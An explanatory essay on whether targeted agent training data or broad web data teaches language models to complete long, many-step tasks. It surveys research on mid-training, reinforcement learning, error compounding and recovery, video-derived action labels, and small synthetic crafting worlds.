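# Targeted training tasks or broad web data: how language models learn to act over long tasks, and what follows for automated AI research

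## What is being compared, and what would count as one side winning?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train by adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) so that it better predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web. An agent is such a model that repeatedly acts through tools and reads the results until it stops. Developers also train models on material made to improve them as agents, such as records of agents at work, practice environments with automatic scoring, and the outputs of stronger models. How much each kind of data contributes to competence at long, many-step tasks is an open question. The answer would help developers decide what to pay for next, and it bears on whether AI systems could keep improving AI once unused human writing runs low.

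### Three stages of training

Few developers publish their whole process, but the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models did so in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest of its six models, with 375 billion parameters, went through the three stages that are now usual.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the compute. The model predicted the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual writing. Mid-training kept the same objective for about 1.9 trillion more tokens of selected data: long documents, reasoning, code, examples of following instructions, and trajectories (full records of an agent's attempts at tasks). The team also extended the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from 8,000 tokens to 512,000 during this stage.

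In post-training, the team used reinforcement learning (RL) to make five specialist versions of the model for particular kinds of work. In RL, a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Each specialist practised in RL environments, which are simulated workplaces that can be reset, such as a sandboxed computer or a search engine, and a program scored the outcome. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one model, looked for what it still did badly, and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers.

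The borders between training stages are conventions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines mid-training as an intermediate phase, typically with less data than pretraining and more than the final stage. The term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, according to *OctoThinker* (2025). *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists several leading coding models whose developers now use hundreds of billions of tokens of agentic, long-context data at this stage. Because mid-training uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, a developer can replace web pages with an equal number of tokens of agent trajectories, which makes it a natural stage at which to compare the two.

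### One bug, from report to patch

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. A language model receives the report and access to the program's code. Software called a harness executes the model's commands and returns the output. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the harness from the agent itself because the same model can finish longer tasks in a better harness.

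The model writes a short thought ("The date-handling code must be somewhere in this folder") and issues a search command. The harness runs the command and adds a list of files to the model's context. The model opens the most likely file, writes a small test that triggers the crash, edits the function that adds one to the year, and runs the program's other tests, two of which now fail. The model reads the error messages, revises the edit, and runs the tests again. They pass, so it submits the patch. A grader then runs its own tests and records success or failure.

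Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, write such a trajectory as a sequence of triples, (t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂) and so on, each made of a thought, an action and a result. They sort the actions into eight kinds: exploring files, locating the fault, searching, reproducing the bug, generating a fix, running tests, refactoring and explaining. Real attempts are longer than the calendar example. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, and counted 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 per attempt. The model's weights stay fixed during an attempt, so whatever it concludes about the program, right or wrong, exists only in its context.

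### Broad and targeted are ends of a scale

The terms "web data" and "targeted data" combine three separate choices. The first is where the data comes from. People may have written it for their own reasons, or people, programs or models may have produced it for training. The second is how developers select it, which ranges from taking everything to keeping only what resembles a chosen task. The third is the order in which they train the model on it, either shuffling all the data together from the start or saving some for a particular stage.

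A single model's training can combine targeted and broad choices. The *K2-Horizon* team generated roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining, which is a targeted source. It selected the data mix by predicted benchmark scores, a targeted criterion, which led it to choose a mix heavy in web text. It also added agent trajectories as soon as it began lengthening the context window, rather than waiting until post-training.

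Even an ordinary web corpus is partly targeted. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filtered collection, keeps about 2% of the raw crawl. Its last filter is a classifier that favours pages resembling two sources, a forum for simple explanations and a set of instruction-and-answer examples, which its makers chose by testing candidates against benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) states that "Every data selection method inherently has a target," and makes the target explicit by ranking web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. In experiments with over 500 models, training on pages selected this way matched the accuracy of DCLM-Baseline with 2.1 times less compute, and that of unfiltered data with 4.7 times less. Models trained on data selected for the ten benchmarks used for scoring did best on those ten but lost some breadth. Models trained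 on data selected for 39 other benchmarks still equalled or beat the baselines on the ten. All of these benchmarks are poor stand-ins for agent work because they consist mostly of short questions, so the compute savings are weak evidence about long tasks.

More selection is not always better, either. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of 670 million web tokens and on five filtered versions of it. Filtering helped when the models were small or the training runs were short. For models with at least 330 million parameters, trained for long enough, the unfiltered sample gave the lowest prediction error. A claim that targeted data wins is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model size and length of training.

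### Why length changes the problem

Imagine a task of 100 steps in which every step must succeed, and each succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of finishing is p¹⁰⁰. At 99% reliability per step that comes to 37%; at 99.9% it comes to 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how long a task can be before success falls to a given level s:

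H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has even odds (s = 0.5) of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the task can be about 693 steps long. This gain of 0.9 percentage points per step is hard to see on a short test, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same odds.

The calculation treats every error as fatal, which is its largest omission. In the calendar example, the first edit broke two tests and the attempt still succeeded. If an agent errs on one step in a hundred but repairs nine out of ten errors, and the repairs take no extra steps, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage and the chance of success rises from 37% to 90%. Training can therefore help an agent complete longer tasks by preventing errors or by teaching it to repair them, and some kinds of data may help with only one of these.

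Agents have a lot of room to improve at repairing their errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate each step of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The decisive error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the end, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, give a rough indication from both successful and failed runs. After a failed test, the pretrained version of one model, Qwen3.5-35B, made a valid new edit 32% of the time, and the post-trained version did so 64% of the time. The two versions ran under different harness arrangements, so post-training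 may not explain the whole difference.

Errors can also depart from independence in the other direction, because one error can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and told them at every turn which word's number to add to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it got the whole sequence right less than half the time. When the researchers put wrong totals in the history, accuracy on later turns dropped further. Models that reason in writing before they answer were largely unaffected by these wrong totals.

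Whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a real task goes on is hard to establish. The usual evidence is the time horizon published by METR, an independent evaluator, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent completes half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the risk per minute is constant. He withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton fitted a falling risk to every model. But a mixture of tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure per hour and half carry 1%. Then 26% of attempts fail in the first hour, but only 17% of the survivors fail in the second, because more of the remaining attempts are at the safer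 tasks.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved a general version of this: success-versus-length curves of the usual shapes cannot rule out a risk that rises within each task. Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps that the short and long versions shared. The longer lists in the prompt appeared to be the largest cause. So a step inside a long task can be harder than the same step alone. Chen and colleagues call independent compounding a useful null model, which seems right because it explains why small gains in reliability matter so much, though it does not predict how any particular agent will perform.

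### What a fair comparison needs

Almost nobody has compared targeted data with web data by training models from scratch. A network with random weights cannot read a bug report or write a command. If it practised in an RL environment, every attempt would fail and there would be no success to reinforce. Nearly every study of a targeted method therefore begins with a web-trained model. A gain shows what the method adds to web data, but not that the method could replace web data. These experiments can only show how best to use additional effort or compute on a given web-trained model.

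A fair comparison needs two copies of the same starting model and equal spending on each. One copy gets the targeted data and the other gets additional broad data. Matching token counts is not enough, because tokens don't capture all the spending. A common estimate of the compute for ordinary training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, but this leaves out the compute RL uses to produce attempts, the compute used to run a teacher model, and the engineers' time that practice environments require. Both copies should then go through the same final training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* compares mid-training options after an identical round of supervised fine-tuning, because cheaper measurements taken before fine-tuning did not reliably predict the final results.

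A comparison should change only one thing at a time, but real training runs seldom allow this. In a study by Qin and colleagues, an in-house model's single-attempt success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 10% to 27% over one stage of training. That stage both introduced trajectories and quadrupled the length of text the model trained on, so the two effects cannot be separated.

Chance also affects scores. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on the same 500 issues, and an agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. A two-point lead based on one run of each agent is therefore not enough to count as a win.

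Repeated attempts can also be scored in two ways. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) defines avg@k as the mean of cᵢ/k over all tasks, where cᵢ is the number of successes in k attempts at task i, and pass@k as the share of tasks with at least one success. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on both avg@4 and pass@4. An agent that solves every task half the time has the same avg@4, but a pass@4 of about 94%. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved an average of 34.4% of issues per attempt, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and only 15.5% all five times. If training raises avg@k and leaves pass@k unchanged, the model has become more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. A higher pass@k means the model can solve more of the tasks within k attempts. For someone who gets one attempt and cannot check the result,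 avg@k is the more relevant score.

### Three tests of rising difficulty

A better score on the practice tasks proves little, because the model may have memorised them. The easiest informative test uses new tasks of the same kind, such as fixing bugs in other programs, with the same tools and the same sort of grading. A harder test uses more demanding tasks than those in training, such as a change that spans twenty files and takes several times as many steps. The hardest test puts the agent in an unfamiliar environment, such as an airline's system where it has to rebook a traveller's flights under rules it has never seen.

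In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) give a usable criterion for the last of these. They define an environment as a set of executable rules that determine which actions exist, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A task is a goal within those rules, together with its constraints, starting conditions and success check. By these definitions, a new bug is a new task in the same environment, while the airline's system is a new environment. Zhang and colleagues argue that only practice across many environments produces agents that adapt to new ones, a claim that needs to be tested by experiment.

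The three tests can give different results for the same data. If a targeted method beats equal spending on broad data at fixing new bugs but loses to it on airline customer service tasks, it has produced a specialized model. That may be exactly what a software company wants, but it is weak evidence for the larger claim that targeted practice teaches a model to act. Even small changes of setting can affect scores. When Qin and colleagues moved one pretrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, from one harness to another on the same 500 issues, its average success rate rose from 22% to 33%.

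## What does broad web data teach a model about acting, and what does it leave out?

A model trained only to predict web text can do part of an agent's job. In the calendar example, the model's training data includes explanations of leap years, date functions in several programming languages, and forum advice about similar crashes. It also includes some debugging advice, such as reproducing the bug first, changing one thing at a time, and checking the edge cases.

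Models can combine these fragments into working strategies. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled pretrained models up to 2,048 times on the hardest questions of a mathematics competition. Among many failures, they found long, correct solutions in which the model checked and revised its work, before any RL had rewarded it for doing so. Some of this ability may come from synthetic text rather than from what people put on the web, because developers now mix synthetic text into pretraining, as the *K2-Horizon* team did.

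### Text about a task and a record of the task

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that for most tasks the web holds descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of the steps that make up the task. Reed compares this to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. Reed observes that a model can write persuasive strategy advice for the card game Dominion and still play it badly, because training rewarded advice that resembles other advice and never checked whether the advice won games. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," Reed writes, referring to the code-sharing site and a round of start-up funding. Code is the exception in this account, because the text of a program is the work itself.

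The distinction is useful, but it slightly overstates how much of the process code records. A public repository holds the finished program and a series of saved versions. If a person had fixed the calendar bug, the repository would show one changed function and perhaps a new test. It would not show the search for the right file, the first edit that broke two tests, or the reading of the error messages. So even code is mostly a record of results, and it leaves out the repair of errors, which long tasks depend on. The web also holds some records of process outside code, such as forum threads in which someone tries one fix after another and reports what happened. Reed does not measure how much of either kind there is.

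Experiments on the "knowing-doing gap" fit Reed's distinction. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) asked Google's Gemma2 27B to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The model first had to write out a standard rule, which adds a bonus to the average payoff of rarely tried options, and then compute each option's value. It got the values approximately right but did not reliably choose the option with the highest value. In *VideoGameBench* (2025), a model wrote that it should leave a room by the door to its lower left, then repeatedly pressed "down" without lining up with the door.

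Newer studies also find this gap. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated what agents in simple grid worlds believed about their situation, partly from the models' internal activity. The agents often had the relevant information more reliably than they acted on it. On the benchmark in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), the gap was the largest source of error for every strong system, though it had several causes, including distraction by irrelevant cues and a poor choice of the next sub-goal. These studies show that adding more facts would not fix many of the failures, but they cannot show that a shortage of action records causes the gap, because none of them varied the pretraining data.

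### Does RL add abilities or bring out what pretraining left?

If a web-trained model already has most of the pieces, RL might only make its good attempts more frequent. The arithmetic of a common algorithm, GRPO, gives some reason to expect this. For each task the model makes a group of attempts, often eight, and each attempt i receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

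Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight attempts at a task fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to training, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. With pass-or-fail rewards and a success probability of q per attempt, the probability that all eight attempts score the same is q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate that this is 43% when q is 0.1 and 66% when q is 0.05. When q is 0.001, it exceeds 99%, so almost all the compute spent on such a task is wasted.

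Yue and colleagues tested whether RL lets a model solve problems that its base model, the model before RL, can't. They compared base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version in 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily.

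Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that current RL makes existing solutions easier to sample without adding new ones. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning outperformed its base model at every k.

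Other results support this. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports significant gains in mathematics from RL on very few problems, even a single one, which is too little to teach much mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29.

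The losses at large k also have a plausible explanation. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), RL can commit a model to a wrong approach before it has sampled the rare right one. If so, the losses should occur on problems that the base model solves only occasionally, where many attempts are most useful.

One reply is that the RL runs were too short. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that prolonged RL can widen the range of problems a model solves. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also reports that 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the scoring ignored answer format. The higher average could still come from solutions the base model sometimes found, so this result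 is stronger evidence that longer training helps than that it creates new abilities.

Cai and colleagues instead changed what the model practised on. In each of three rounds, they found problems the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran ordinary RL. Across five starting models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base, while RL without the teacher's solutions lowered it by 0.5. The new solutions came from the teacher, so the experiment shows that RL can build on a very small amount of outside help.

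Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, used no teacher. They invented algebraic systems, one of them disguised as knitting instructions, so that pretraining could not have supplied the answers. The models practised only single operations and were then tested on chains of two to five. Before RL, the models had failed some chains in all 128 attempts. After RL, they could solve 22.6% of those chains at least one time in eight, and on the chains they could solve, they succeeded 60% of the time on average. The paper's explanation is that RL improved steps the models could already sometimes do, and that these improvements compound over a chain. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes the chain 0.24% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes it 17% of the time. After RL, the models also got worse at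 some single operations that they had previously done well.

### What pass@k can and cannot settle

The example of Wang and colleagues also exposes a weakness in the debate, because whether RL "created" an ability depends on how many attempts the tester samples. For a single problem with success probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches 1 as k grows for any p above zero. A model that completes a chain 0.24% of the time has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 99% chance in 2,000. Zero successes in 128 attempts show only that the success rate is probably below about 2.3%.

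A second difficulty with large k, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out, is that a model with enough attempts can guess a short numerical answer, so every problem eventually looks solvable. The paper proposes counting the problems a model solves with at least a stated reliability. Popular RL methods ranked differently under this measure than under either pass@1 or pass@k at large k. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover on programming tasks, where guessing is less of a problem because a random program will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

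Pass@k is a good measure of what a model can solve within a given number of attempts. If the base model overtakes the RL-trained one at k = 128, RL has made some solutions harder to find. If the RL-trained model stays ahead up to the largest number of attempts anyone would run, RL has extended what the model can do in practice. The number of attempts needed rises quickly as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each of 30 steps right 70% of the time, with no chance to repair errors, would finish about once in 44,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it would finish about once in five. Even if training only brought out an ability the first agent already had, nobody could have used that ability before the training.

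### The newest results for agents

Yue and colleagues suggested that interaction over many turns might let RL go further, because the environment supplies information the model lacked. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), using a 7-billion-parameter model with a search tool. Some questions needed two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. One copy of the model practised with RL on 200 problems, and another learned by imitating expert trajectories for the same problems. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that needed linked searches, the base model solved 77, the RL-trained copy 81 and the imitator 73. The RL-trained copy was slightly behind the base model on a single attempt and ahead with 64, the reverse of the pattern in the mathematics experiments.

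The RL-trained copy's advantage over the base model is weak evidence. It rests on five questions that only the RL-trained copy solved and one that only the base model solved, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The evidence for its advantage over the imitator is stronger, with nine questions that only the RL-trained copy solved and one that only the imitator solved. The imitator also produced only about 15 different search sequences per question, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the RL-trained copy. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain from RL to reweighting strategies that the base model already had.

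Zhu and colleagues found a more consistent advantage for RL on four kinds of multi-turn task, including programming and database queries. To find the source of this advantage, they compared the next actions of the base and RL-trained versions of a small model in identical situations. The RL-trained version acted better in only 47% of the programming situations and 43% of those in a grid-world puzzle, but these figures rose to 67% and 66% when the researchers first inserted a mistake. Starting from a mistake, the RL-trained version finished 38.5% of the programming tasks, against 22.9% for the base version.

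RL had thus improved recovery more than the average step, whereas in the algebra experiments it had improved the steps themselves. A model can complete longer tasks by making fewer errors or by recovering from them, and the kind of practice seems to affect which it learns. A model that practises single operations has no earlier errors of its own to repair. Recovery also requires extra turns. With only a quarter of the turns, the RL-trained version did worse than the base model at programming, scoring 29.2% to the base's 34.0% with eight attempts. With all the turns, it led by 59.0% to 48.3%.

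A much larger model produced similar results. Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI applied RL to Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, using 1,700 of the company's own tasks. On a benchmark of adding features to existing software, the model's failed attempts before this training still passed a median of 86% of the tests for the new behaviour. The model tended to drop a requirement, test only the cases its code already handled, break something that had worked, or trust an assumption it had not checked. RL raised its score on the benchmark from 31.0% to 43.4%. The researchers concluded that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed, and that RL had taught it how to finish work rather than adding knowledge. But Kimi K2.7 Code was already a specialised coding model, so not all of that knowledge came from web pretraining.

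### Recovering actions from public sources

A middle way between web pretraining and purpose-made practice is to recover actions from material that people published for other reasons. Code history is the most orderly source. Each commit, or saved change, pairs the program before with the program after, usually with a message about the purpose. Mehta and colleagues describe SWE-RL (2025), which trains a model on these histories and rewards it for patches that resemble the ones people wrote. Computing the reward takes little compute because it doesn't require running the software, but it can give a low score to a correct fix that looks different. The model also has to work out the steps between the two versions itself.

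Video shows more of the steps but omits the keystrokes and mouse movements. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI inferred these missing actions in Minecraft. The company paid people to play while software recorded their screens, keys and mouse, which produced 1,962 hours of labelled video. The researchers used this video to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action at a given moment from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's result. The network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. The researchers then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, filtered from 270,000, and trained a second network to predict the players' actions from past frames alone.

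The second network could cut down trees and make simple items, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. It was mainly useful as a starting point for RL. Cutting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, so an agent pressing keys at random has almost no chance of earning a reward, and RL from random weights achieved almost nothing. RL after video pretraining and an extra round of imitation on videos of early play produced a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. People given the same task succeeded in 12%. As the researchers had hypothesised, the labeller needed little labelled video. Their tests suggest that about 100 hours would have been enough, which they estimated would cost about $2,000 to record.

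Since 2025 several groups have applied the method to ordinary computer use:

- *Watch and Learn* (2025) trains its labeller on about 600,000 pairs of consecutive screens and reduces computer use to six actions, such as click, scroll and type.
- *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) detects clicks, drags and typing in unlabelled screen recordings, including online tutorials.
- *D2E* (2025) uses 2,600 hours of recorded desktop activity to train a labeller that also works on games it has never seen.
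- *Video-as-Experience* (2026) adds the soundtrack, in which a narrator may explain what the pictures leave unclear.

Labelled recordings are still scarce compared with raw video. *CUA-Suite* (2026) describes its 55 hours of expert desktop recordings, which cover 10,000 tasks, as the largest open collection of its kind. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* reports training on part of a collection of 11 million hours of screen recordings, which the company labelled with its own inverse dynamics model. The company says that the model can explore complex websites and carry out sequences of steps in design software, and that it keeps improving with scale. Comparing it directly with a model trained on web text for the same money would show more about the value of the video.

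The method has limits that more hours of recordings will not remove. A recording shows what a person did but seldom why, and people who make tutorials tend to cut their mistakes. Much of the work in Reed's examples, such as negotiating, never appears on a screen. The method also depends on web pretraining. *VideoAgentTrek* built its labeller from Qwen2.5-VL, a model pretrained on images and text, and p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* uses a newer model from the same family.

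### The same practice from different starting points

The Minecraft project also shows how much the result of targeted training depends on the pretraining before it. Baker and colleagues took snapshots of their network throughout video pretraining and gave each one the same fine-tuning on recordings of people building houses. Later snapshots kept getting better after fine-tuning, even though their play without it stopped improving about a third of the way through pretraining. A developer who looked only at play without fine-tuning would therefore have ended pretraining too early.

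The researchers also varied the amount of video. After identical fine-tuning, only the network pretrained on all 70,000 hours could make stone tools. That network was also about seven times larger than the others, so the extra video may not fully explain the result.

When RL started from the general video network, the agent learned to build furnaces but never to smelt iron, probably because the network almost never tried smelting. RL reached the diamond pickaxe when the network had first been trained further to imitate videos of early play. Those videos were already in the pretraining data, and imitating them added no new behaviour on its own, but it made useful actions common enough for RL to find and reinforce.

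Language models show a similar dependence. In the algebra experiments, Qwen models kept most of their existing skills during RL, while Llama and Gemma models lost more of theirs under the same procedure. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which controlled the training data at every stage, found that models could transfer a skill to rare contexts only if pretraining had included at least a small number of examples of those contexts.

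Developers can lower the threshold by giving partial credit for each requirement met, as Mehta and colleagues did, so that the closest attempt in a group of failures could still score highest. Even so, how much a model gains from 1,700 practice tasks depends on its starting ability. The same tasks might do little for a weaker model that almost never comes close to completing them, or for a stronger one that already completes them. Two targeted methods tested on different starting models therefore cannot be ranked by their gains alone.

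## What do models trained from scratch in small artificial worlds show?

How much a model gains from practice depends on what it could already do, and nobody knows exactly what a web-trained model could already do. Its training text is too large to search for every skill, let alone every combination of skills. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small models from random weights on data they generated themselves. They know every example the model has seen, and can remove one kind to see what the model can no longer do.

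### A world made of recipes

Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a crafting game for *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*. It has three separate domains: fantasy alchemy, livestock farming and electronic assembly. Each domain has five levels, with 40 categories of item per level and 20 named items per category. Recipes combine categories into new ones at higher levels, and 70% of items need two ingredients while the rest need one. The agent gets a target, a starting stock of items labelled by category, and up to 20 turns. The prompt never includes the recipes, so the model has to learn them in training.

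Suppose the agent must make a Ruby Matrix, which requires a Nymph Gel and a Quartz Solution. It has neither. Its stock holds a Mithril Lump, a Sylph Filament, a Crystal Speck and a Glow Frond, plus a Lunar Sprig and an Obsidian Chip that the task does not need. A Nymph Gel requires one item from the Mithril Nugget category and one from the Sylph Thread category. The Mithril Lump and the Sylph Filament fit these categories, so the agent combines them first and gets spring jelly, a kind of Nymph Gel. On the second turn it makes a Quartz Solution from the Crystal Speck and the Glow Frond, and on the third it combines the two products. Combining the Lunar Sprig with the Obsidian Chip would have produced nothing and wasted a turn.

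Short tasks take 1 to 5 steps, middle tasks 6 to 8, and long tasks 9 to 12. The models have about 100 million parameters, start from random weights and learn by imitating correct plans one turn at a time. The test tasks use the same recipes as the training tasks, but with combinations of items that did not appear in training. Success on them shows that a model can plan new tasks under the rules it was trained on, but not whether it could handle new rules.

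### Short tasks do not add up to long ones

In the main experiment, Men and colleagues varied only the mix of task lengths in training. A model trained on all the short tasks and nothing longer solved 93.12% of short test tasks at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), but only 0.83% of the middle tasks and 0.00% of the long ones. The short training tasks included plans of up to five steps, so the model had already learned to chain recipes, but it almost never completed chains of six or eight.

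When the researchers then added 5% of the available middle-length data, or roughly 2,000 plans, pass@8 on middle tasks rose to 51.88%. They report that adding 5% of the long data raised the score on long tasks from 0.00% to 11.46%, and conclude that minimal exposure to long tasks is enough to activate long-range planning.

The second comparison is unfair because the model that scored 0.00% was trained only on short tasks, while the one that scored 11.46% was also trained on all the middle-length tasks. The right control is a model trained on all the short and middle-length tasks, which scored 2.71%.

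| Training data | Share of examples from long tasks | Pass@8 on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks only | 0% | 0.00% |
| All short and middle tasks | 0% | 2.71% |
| The same, plus 5% of the long data | 0.9% | 11.46% |
| The same, plus half of the long data | 8.4% | 78.54% |
| The same, plus all of the long data | 15.5% | about 72% |

That control solved 13 of the 480 long test tasks. Adding 5% of the long data raised this to 55, and adding ten times as much raised it to 377. A little data was enough for the step from short to middle tasks, but not for the step from middle to long.

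Even the corrected figures are shaky, because the paper gives a single score for each mix, without error bars, and some of the scores are odd. The average success rate per attempt on middle tasks was 45% with 5% of the middle data, 49% with half of it and 88% with all of it. It then fell to 42% when the researchers added 5% of the long data, and returned to 88% with half of the long data. It is hard to see why some 8,000 extra examples among 919,000 should halve a model's success on tasks it had already learned. Models may learn a general procedure for working through recipes in some training runs but not in others, so that scores land near 45% or near 88% partly by luck. If so, a second run of the 5% mix could score well above 11.46%, or below it. Training on each mix several times would show how much the scores vary by chance.

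### Plans with and without the reasoning

In that experiment, the text before each action in the training examples named the target, its recipe and the missing ingredients. It then gave the recipe for a missing ingredient, and so on, down to something the agent could make immediately. Men and colleagues call this an internal world model because the text predicts what each combination will produce. They also trained a model on the same tasks using only the actions.

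Writing out the predicted states raised the average success rate by 9.4 percentage points on short tasks, 39.3 on medium-length tasks and 45.8 on long ones. The action-only model learned faster at first but levelled off sooner. However, the model with reasoning writes about seven times as many tokens per turn.

Planning ahead may not explain all of the gain. The longer examples state the recipes outright, so the model trained on them also received much more information per task than the action-only model, which had to infer the recipes from which items go together. Under either explanation, a log of actions is much less useful as training data than a log that also includes the reasons for them. Screen recordings without narration and code histories that keep only the finished change both have this drawback.

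### What flawed demonstrations do

All of these demonstrations were correct, but records collected from real agents include mistakes. Men and colleagues therefore rewrote part of the training data in a flawed style, in which the agent skips the reasoning, picks items directly from its stock and gets nothing. The average success rate over the three task lengths was 79.29% with correct examples only, 26.13% with equal numbers of correct and flawed examples, and 15.19% when flawed examples outnumbered correct ones two to one. With that last mix, the model solved no long tasks.

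The total amount of data stayed the same, so the models trained on mixed data also had fewer correct examples. That can't be the main cause, because halving the short-task data in the earlier experiment lowered pass@8 on short tasks only from 93.12% to 86.88%. Men and colleagues blame errors that accumulate over a long plan, but lost turns alone would not do so much damage. If each turn had an even chance of being flawed, and a flawed turn did no harm beyond using up a turn, an agent that got all the remaining turns right would still finish a ten-step plan within 20 turns 59% of the time. The actual success rate on long tasks with the equal mix was 0.94%. Either the model used the flawed style more often than its share of the data, or one flawed turn made another more likely. The model had not lost the correct style, since later distillation from a teacher restored part of the lost performance.

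Errors in training data can help a model learn if they are corrected immediately. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes another controlled world, of grade-school mathematics problems, in which some pretraining examples contained a mistake followed immediately by its correction. Models trained on these examples did better than models trained on the same amount of error-free data. They also rarely made mistakes of their own, even when the examples contained many.

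RL can have a similar effect. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) trained one model partly on problems whose reasoning began with a deliberate error, and another only on clean problems. Both scored 41% on an ordinary mathematics test. On problems with a misleading start, the first scored 24% and the second 19%. Training only on clean problems had made the second model slightly easier to mislead than it was before.

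Whether an error helps or harms seems to depend on whether the record includes its repair. In the crafting game's flawed records, the agent never detects a problem and keeps making bad choices until its turns run out. For real agent data, this suggests keeping attempts in which the model repairs its own error, as in the calendar example, and discarding those in which the error goes uncorrected.

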